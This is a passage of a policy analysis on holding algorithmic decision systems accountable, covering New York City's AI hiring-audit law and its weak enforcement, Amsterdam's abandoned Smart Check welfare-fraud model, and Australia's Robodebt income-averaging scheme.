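| **Employer** | Gets the audit done, posts a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool, and notifies applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using it |
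| **Auditor** | Calculates how the tool treats people of different sexes and races |
| **Applicant** | Reads the notice and the audit, decides whether to apply, and complains if something is missing |
| **Department of Consumer and Worker Protection** | Writes the rules, receives complaints and seeks fines |

The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. An employer can also satisfy the notice rule by posting a general statement in the jobs section of its website.

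The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer who used an unaudited tool all year could owe more than half a million dollars. The law gives applicants no new right to sue but preserves any they already had.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the reasoning behind this design. If job seekers can see which employers use biased tools, they can apply elsewhere, and employers will then want fairer tools from vendors. This depends on applicants finding and understanding the audits.

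### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department's rules limit this phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies on the tool's output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

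Coverage therefore depends on both what a program does and how an employer uses it. Suppose three firms buy the same program, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. The first interviews everybody who scores above 80, so the law applies. The second gives the score half the weight and splits the rest between experience and a writing test, so the law also applies. The third gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. As long as it never uses the score to overrule them, it needs no audit or notice. An applicant to all three firms could not tell which of them the law covers.

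Each employer makes this judgement about itself, and Wright and colleagues found no formal procedure for challenging it. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, also excludes software that searches for candidates and invites them to apply, because the law protects only people who have already applied for a specific job. For instance, a program that never shows a vacancy to older women would need no audit.

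### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If 200 men apply and the tool advances 80 of them, their selection rate is 40%. If 150 women apply and it advances 42, their rate is 28%. The women's impact ratio is their rate divided by the men's, or 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial and ethnic group and for combinations such as Black women. The city's example of a completed audit contains 23 ratios.

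Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can miss bias in who gets interviewed, because few employers interview half of the people who apply. If 200 men and 200 women apply and 100 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 of those are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get an interview, which is a ratio of 0.33.

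A single applicant can change a small group's ratio considerably. In the city's example, a tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more success would have raised it to 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which means that the smallest minorities may not be checked at all.

### No pass mark

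American federal agencies have long used the "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a practice harms a group. This is a rule of thumb, and a ratio below 0.80 doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The women's ratio in the first example, 0.70, would fall below the threshold.

Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. The department's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to a bad result. Under this law, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool.

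Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so publishing an audit is riskiest for the employers with the worst results, which gives them a reason to hide those results. Lawyers for rejected applicants can use a published ratio of 0.33 to identify an employer worth investigating. Wright and colleagues pointed out that an employer may reasonably consider an unlikely city fine a smaller risk than a federal case or a private lawsuit.

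Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and from using AI in those decisions without telling employees, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Illinois does not require employers to publish an audit, whereas New York City requires one but sets no standard for discriminatory effect.

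New York's reliance on other laws has also become riskier. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued against enforcing discrimination law on the basis of unequal outcomes, which an impact ratio measures.

### What students found on employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined job seeker could find the required documents. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers and their pages on two job sites. The students had up to 30 minutes for each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

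They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Even trained students had trouble telling these documents from privacy policies and diversity statements. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it. The 18 audits therefore don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. They would mean that 90% complied if only 20 employers used a covered tool, or 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance": a missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is hiding a bad result. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email.

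Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, which may be the law's clearest effect on an employer in the study. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since the people who replaced the tools may be more biased.

There is better evidence that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.80, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One New York employer had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

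### What 116 published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

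In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This figure is not directly comparable with the nine in 386 that Wright and colleagues found, because it includes any audit with a low ratio, even if the audit's other 22 ratios are higher. With groups as small as 17 people, some low ratios will also occur by chance. The figure therefore shows that some employers published audits despite a low ratio, but not that half of the tools discriminate.

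Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Applicants may decline to give their race or sex, and the department doesn't allow auditors to infer either from other data.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *a* known applicants, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

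*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and failed, and the upper limit applies if they all belonged to it and succeeded. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 36 of 80 Black applicants, or 45%. The published ratio is 0.90. If another 40 applicants did not state their race, the true rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 30% to 63%. With the white rate still at 50%, the ratio could be as low as 0.60 or as high as 1.27.

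On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could actually have been below 0.80. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that a published ratio of 0.90 proves little when it leaves out many applicants, but neither estimates how many tools are biased.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. About 16% of the reports relied on "test data", which the rules allow when an employer has too few real records. The department set no requirements for such data. One audit used data that gave every group the same selection rate. Another auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, a method that will usually find no bias even if the tool is biased against real applicants.

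### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective".

They made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints and enquiries. Three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

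The department had also done its own review of 32 bias audits that companies had posted, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, though one company may account for several. Even so, differences in judgement alone can't easily explain the gap. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. Its review also could not catch employers that had posted no audit.

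Gerchick and colleagues' work suggests that some problems were easy to find. In 86% of the audits they collected, the researchers could not identify the date the employer began using the tool, although employers must publish it. Some employers may have posted the date on another page, but an official with a checklist could have asked them about it. As of mid-2025, the researchers knew of no enforcement action under the law.

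### Why two complaints prove very little

A department that waits for complaints relies on what McCubbins and Schwartz called fire alarms. To complain, an applicant must first discover that software assessed them, learn that the law exists, work out that the employer should have published an audit, and reach the right office.

Suppose employers put 20,000 applicants through unaudited tools. One in ten applicants finds out that software was involved, one in ten of those knows about the law, and one in twenty of those calls 311. If three-quarters of those ten calls never reach the department, it hears from two or three people. It might hear from as many in a city where nearly every employer obeyed the law, so the department cannot tell from the number of complaints whether violations are common or rare.

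The first step is the hardest because the employer controls it. An applicant normally learns about the tool from the employer's notice, so an employer who illegally sends no notice also leaves the applicant with no reason to complain. Enforcement by complaint is therefore most likely to work at companies that have already complied. Applicants can't learn about the tool from a rejection either. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann said that applicants are rejected, hear nothing or move to the next round, "and you don't know why".

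The department's guidance makes the task harder still by asking people who complain to give the tool's name and type, although the law doesn't require employers to include the name in their notices. Connecticut will avoid this mistake. Cunningham and Witt report that, from October 2027, employers there must disclose a tool's trade name, purpose, and data sources.

Applicants also have little to gain from complaining. The department deals only with missing audits and notices, and refers allegations of discrimination to the city's human rights commission. A successful complaint to the department might lead to a fine, but it would not get the applicant an interview. Ayres and Braithwaite's union representatives were in a much stronger position because they could bring a case themselves.

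### The department's reply and the changes of 2026

Before the Comptroller's report, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that her staff were not experts in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given them no new money to enforce it (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She noted that there had been few complaints and promised to continue an "education-first approach".

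Lack of money is a fair excuse for doing little, but it doesn't justify treating the small number of complaints as reassuring. Lack of legal power is a weaker excuse. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Yet the department had reviewed 32 audits without a complaint to prompt it, and the city's lawyers can go to court to enforce the law.

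After the audit, the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The last promise matters most because a demonstration could show an official how much weight an employer gives to a score, which applicants cannot see.

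In January 2026 the department also got a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who as a federal official had rebuked Facebook for its treatment of the New York University researchers. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the department. It names algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that, in a speech before a Council hearing in October, Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws.

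New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May by Council member Julie Won would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaints portal. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose fines. The portal would deal with the misdirected calls but would not help applicants who don't know that software rejected them, so the department will still need to inspect employers who have posted no audit.

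### What an auditor needs to see

The law sets a reasonably strict test of an auditor's independence. An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the tool's seller. But the employer or the seller still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The department neither approves auditors nor keeps a list of them. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked data on the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

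Wright and colleagues cite an experiment in India that suggests a possible remedy. Environmental auditors reported more truthfully when researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. New York could do something similar by charging employers a fee and choosing the auditors itself.

Independence would still be of limited use without the right evidence. The rules let employers pool their records, and an employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, half of them women, one employer might supply 50 men and 50 women and advance 30 of the men and 15 of the women, so that women advance at 0.50 times the rate of men. If the other employers advanced exactly half of each sex, the ratio for the pool would be 0.99. The employer could post that figure on its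 website, and readers could not tell from it how the employer's own female applicants fared.

To judge one employer's use of a tool, an auditor would need that employer's records for each type of job, the cut-off it applied, the version of the tool, and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. These would show whether groups fared differently. Finding out why requires more, such as the tool's training data and the ability to rerun an application with one detail changed. Employers usually lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors normally have that access. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in audits posted by different employers. Pooled data may be the reason, but the published documents contained no explanation.

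### Who answers for a tool with several makers

Local Law 144 makes the employer solely responsible for complying. According to the department's guidance, the vendor that created a tool "is not responsible for a bias audit". Vendors may commission an audit, and many do, but the employer pays the fine if nobody has. The city had a practical reason for this rule, since it can regulate employers within its borders more easily than software companies based elsewhere.

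As a result, the party with the legal duty often knows least about the tool. A hospital might buy recruitment software from one company that ranks applicants using a second company's model. That model might use a third company's language model to interpret CVs. If the third company updates its model in March and women's rankings fall, the hospital may not find out until its next annual audit. Even then, the audit result will not explain the cause, and each supplier can plausibly blame another.

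Auditing each tool separately can also miss the combined effect. Suppose one program screens CVs and another scores video interviews.

| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CV screening** | 60% | 51% | 0.85 |
| **Video interview** | 50% | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| **Both stages** | 30% | 21.7% | 0.72 |

Both programs satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the hiring process as a whole does not. Only the employer can see both stages, so the employer should be responsible for the overall result. The vendors should be responsible for what only they can provide, such as records of model changes and access for auditors. An employer can demand these in a contract, although a small firm has little power to negotiate with a large software company.

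Courts may give vendors a stronger reason to cooperate. Mills describes two lawsuits that could extend their liability. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the maker of a hiring tool can itself face discrimination claims. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether an applicant's score is subject to the federal law on consumer reports, which lets people see and dispute reports that companies compile about them. If it is, a rejected applicant could find out that a score existed and check it for mistakes, even if the employer never sent a notice.

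## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: consulting the people it would score

Amsterdam designed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to select welfare applications for investigation. The city explained the software to welfare recipients' representatives about eighteen months before using it on real applications, whereas job applicants in New York often cannot tell that software has assessed them. The representatives asked Amsterdam to abandon the project, but officials changed the design and continued. They stopped the project in November 2023, after a live pilot, because they could not rule out discrimination.

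Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, studied the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the data analysis.

### The scandals behind the project

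Dutch authorities had a bad record with this kind of software. The national government used an algorithm to profile parents who might be defrauding the childcare benefit system, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. A court in The Hague had ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for detecting possible welfare fraud, violated the right to privacy, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's fraud model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Rotterdam told the journalists it had never tested for this. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

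### What Smart Check did

When the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones, about 7% of the total, for investigation. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. Payments could be late during an investigation. The city found nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations.

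Amsterdam wanted software to do the first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the money. The city predicted that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

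Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that mostly adds up separate contributions from each input, so staff can see which inputs raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, income, housing, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left gender, nationality and age out of the final version, and also avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

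The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, lists three human steps after a flag. One enforcement officer checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision. A high score could therefore lead to questions and delay, but it could not by itself cause anyone to be denied a benefit.

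### The reviewers approved and the Participation Council objected

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effect on human rights and followed a demanding framework from the national Court of Audit. Six of the nine government algorithms examined in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) had failed to meet that framework.

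The Participation Council was harder to convince. Its members, up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on work and benefits, whether or not the city asked, but could not block anything. *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam, describes a detailed presentation in late 2021, followed by questions and discussion. Two more meetings did not persuade the members. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, told the journalists: "We distrusted it from the start."

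In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam records three objections:

- The model used variables such as year of birth, and the members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- The city would process personal data about every applicant to find a small number of irregularities.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

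The second objection rested on the members' figure that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. When fraud is that rare, even a good model mostly flags honest people. Suppose it catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 applicants, it would flag 24 of the 30 who committed fraud and 97 of the 970 who did not, so about four in five of the people flagged would not have committed fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, but whether finding them justifies profiling everyone is a political question.

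The city responded to the first objection by removing age and other variables, and says it also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It did not follow the advice to stop. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which describes research on benefit recipients' views of AI and uses Smart Check as an example, suggests that such resistance extends beyond the council. In that research, a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of AI in welfare decisions.

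### What counted as fair

The city also had to decide what to measure. These figures from Lighthouse Reports show how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags, as a share of all applicants** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
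| **Wrong flags, as a share of flags** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

A designer cannot equalise all of these if one group really needs investigating more often. Suppose the model wrongly flags 50 people in each of two groups of 1,000, but correctly flags 100 in the first and 50 in the second. Both groups face the same number of needless investigations, but a third of the flags are wrong in the first group and half in the second.

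The city chose to equalise the second measure, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is defensible, since the investigations were what hurt people. But officials made the choice without a debate among elected councillors. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, later said that politicians had never settled questions such as "What is bias?"

### The first test and the correction

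In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Specialists investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

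The analysts also examined caseworkers' decisions, which few agencies do before introducing software. Caseworkers showed the opposite bias to the model, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

To correct the model, the team used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. In an invented example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the old records needed investigating. One standard method gives each Western case a weight of 1.25 if it needed investigating and 0.83 if it didn't, and swaps these weights for non-Western cases. Each group then contributes the equivalent of 50 cases that needed investigating and 50 that didn't, so the model is less likely to learn to treat signs of a migrant background as signs of a faulty application.

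The correction nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team did not try to correct other biases, and men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. The gap between parents and other applicants widened, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

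Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular district. Testers can keep dividing applicants into smaller groups, but the groups eventually become too small to measure reliably.

### The live pilot

The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot that ran from April to August 2023 according to the city, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The city council learned of the project only in March, too late to debate whether it should go ahead. Under Green's democratic review, councillors would have had to approve the project first.

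Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. Applications it flagged were hardly more likely to need investigating than those picked by caseworkers. Its bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, women 22% more often than men, and applicants with children more often than those without. Caseworkers had the same biases on nationality and gender.

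Conflicting accounts weaken the comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center story describes people reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city without a direct comparison. If so, any difference between the model's results and the caseworkers' might come from the applicants rather than the method.

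Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account of accuracy. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The Lighthouse analysis deserves more weight on accuracy because the journalists published the code and totals behind it. On bias, the city had good reason to be unsure. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men, the difference would be 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. With four times as many wrong flags, chance would still produce a gap of at least 22% about one time in twelve.

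These results depend on an unusual arrangement. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Other welfare offices could let outsiders check their systems this way without exposing anyone's file. But the outsiders have to trust the officials, and Amsterdam could not reproduce every earlier result when it reran parts of its own analysis.

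### Why the bias changed

The model was trained only on people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, so its training records contained no outcomes for anyone else. More than half of the cases in those records needed investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such a high proportion of problem cases will flag too many ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed the over-flagging by raising the 0.56 cut-off.

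The reversal is harder to explain. One possibility is that the correction overshot, because it removes a bias of a particular size and the model's bias may differ among new applicants. Suppose a model wrongly flags 18% of migrants and 14% of everyone else, and a correction moves both figures to 16%. If the next year's applicants have different circumstances, the uncorrected model might wrongly flag 15% of each group. The same correction would then produce 13% for migrants and 17% for everyone else.

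The measurement of wrong flags may have changed too. The city admitted that staff had to use their own judgement about what "needed investigating". If the officers in the pilot were more inclined than the earlier specialists to see a problem in some groups' files, the count of wrong flags would shift even if the model had not changed.

*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, advice on profiling welfare recipients from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, recommends combining several ways of selecting cases, including random sampling. A random sample would show what caseworkers and models both miss, and would provide fairer training data. It would also mean investigating some people whom nobody had a reason to investigate.

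### Who stopped it

In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city end the project. He argued that it inevitably risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. De Koning and others on the team wanted to test the model for about another year. More data would have helped separate bias from chance, but the city would have had to collect it from people applying for help with living costs.

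Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, made the decision and announced it to the city council at the end of the month. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and he could not be certain that it met this requirement. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. After a technical briefing, the council endorsed his decision on 17 April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

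### What the city did next

The city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed the report several times by June 2025.

A 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, lists the safeguards that remained. A person decides every application, a second person checks the decision, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. These steps may catch individual mistakes, but two colleagues with the same habits can easily agree on a biased decision. Complaints are a poor guide to bias here, as they were in New York. Between 2021 and 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated people, but it had recorded only four that mentioned discrimination since 2020.

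The letter also promised lower fines and a clearer distinction between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes. Later that year, Gemeente Amsterdam's internal note *Bespreken raadsinformatiebrief afdoening motie 780* described a change of culture in which staff start from trust and treat an application as a request for help. One of the city's other tools already works on that basis. According to the Algorithm Register, it compares self-employed applicants' answers with other records and automatically grants about 5% of applications. An error in such a tool costs the city money instead of putting an honest applicant under suspicion. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

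### What the public register told people

Dutch public bodies describe their algorithms in the register so that citizens, organisations and the media can check them, according to ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023). Amsterdam submitted Smart Check to the register in spring 2023, around the start of the pilot and a year after the Participation Council had objected. The register could therefore inform residents but gave them little chance to influence the design.

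The entry, last edited in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but does not describe how the pilot went. It still presents the hopes of early 2023 as findings: that the model treats almost all groups more equally than staff do and is better at choosing cases.

Smart Check has a register entry, but Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) estimated that the national register covered only 2% of government algorithms after two years. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the national benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm to find parents who might have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The agency uses it to offer these parents help, but the Court of Audit had warned that what they disclosed could be used in fraud investigations.

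### Whether the consultation worked

On a favourable reading, Amsterdam did what the childcare benefit authorities had failed to do. It tested its model, told critics what it was building, piloted the model on a limited number of people and abandoned it when the results were poor. On the Participation Council's advice, the city removed variables that might have made the model worse. Testing also revealed the caseworkers' bias. The city might never have measured that bias if it had stopped in March 2022, although it could have examined the caseworkers without building any software.

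The testing deserves most of that credit. The Participation Council had objected to profiling applicants at all, but the city treated its objection largely as a list of faults to fix. When the corrected model passed its test, the city went ahead despite the council's advice. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," de Koning said. If the pilot had produced equally good results, the city would probably have kept the model, even though the objection about proportionality would have been just as strong.

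The city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024, soon after the pilot, because an evaluation had found that the system of participation was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The city planned to replace it and, in the meantime, to consult organisations that represent welfare recipients. The decision does not link the abolition to Smart Check.

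A replacement body would not need a veto to have more influence, and a veto would be a lot of power for 15 unelected advisers. The city could instead require the elected council to vote before any live test that the advisers oppose. Under that rule, councillors would have had to vote in 2022 on whether to profile welfare applicants, a year before they actually heard of the project.

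## Robodebt in Australia: official watchdogs and a victims' campaign

Australia's automated welfare-debt system, which critics nicknamed Robodebt, was much cruder than the welfare-fraud model Amsterdam abandoned after scoring nearly 1,600 applications. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used it to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. An ombudsman, a tribunal, the Senate and the Federal Court examined the scheme while it was running. Meanwhile, benefit recipients, volunteers, lawyers and journalists campaigned against it. Several of them identified the fault by early 2017, but the government kept using the method until it faced a lawsuit it expected to lose.

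### How averaging created debts

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had a record of what employers had paid them, often as a single figure for the whole year. The Department of Human Services used software to compare the two records and wrote to people whose figures did not match. If they didn't supply better information, the department recalculated their benefits using income averaging, which spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights.

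Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and claims benefits only while out of work. Their annual earnings are 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so they appear to have had earnings even in the 13 fortnights when they truthfully reported no income. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300.

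| | Real earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Income in each fortnight out of work** | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| **Benefit due each fortnight** | A$500 | A$150 |
| **Benefit due over 13 fortnights** | A$6,500 | A$1,950 |

The person correctly received A$6,500, but the department would demand A$4,550 back.

Income averaging works for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report on the scheme, explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging is unlikely to work for people without standard full-time hours. It suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

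Before 2015, the department seldom used averaging, and when it did, the recipient had usually agreed and other evidence supported the result. Under Robodebt, an average could be the only evidence. Recipients then had to prove that they did not owe the money. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, says this meant searching for old payslips and bank statements. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed.

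In 2017 the department added a manual step before averaging. This couldn't solve the problem, because neither staff nor software can work out from a yearly total when a person earned the money.

### What officials knew before the first letter

People inside the government knew about the fault. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) recounts that in 2014 the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% of them differed. This figure does not show how large the differences were, but it was ample reason to stop and investigate.

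A lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, also advised in 2014 that such debts might not be consistent with it. Early in 2015 officials at Human Services responded by deleting the references to averaging from their proposal. The version that reached a Cabinet committee contained an assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income.

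Front-line staff noticed problems too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

### Volunteers collect the false debts

The department moved the process online in July 2016, and by December recipients were complaining in public. Lyndsey Jackson, the main organiser of the website #NotMyDebt, says it began over the long weekend that started on 30 December. RealKM (2019), a knowledge management magazine, describes a handful of volunteers around Australia, some with debts and some without, who published recipients' accounts and explained how to appeal. SBS's *Meet the regional mums taking on the government's automated debt recovery scheme* adds that the journalist Asher Wolf led the campaign on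 social media and that Jackson taught dozens of women web development, partly to help handle the volume of stories. By November 2019 the site had published 1,231 stories.

Other campaigners, from the group GetUp, automated appeals with a tool called FraudStop. It helped people to appeal, requested their records from the government so that they did not have to find every payslip, and alerted their member of parliament. The Turing Way, an online handbook on data science, points out that this imitated the automation that had produced the debts.

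These recipients could detect a fault much more easily than New York's job applicants. The department had to tell them about the debt to collect it, and anyone who still had their payslips could check the calculation. Advocates soon identified the cause. In early 2017 the head of the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, objected to averaging and the reversed burden of proof. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, responded to her complaints about how the scheme was run but did nothing about averaging or the burden of proof.

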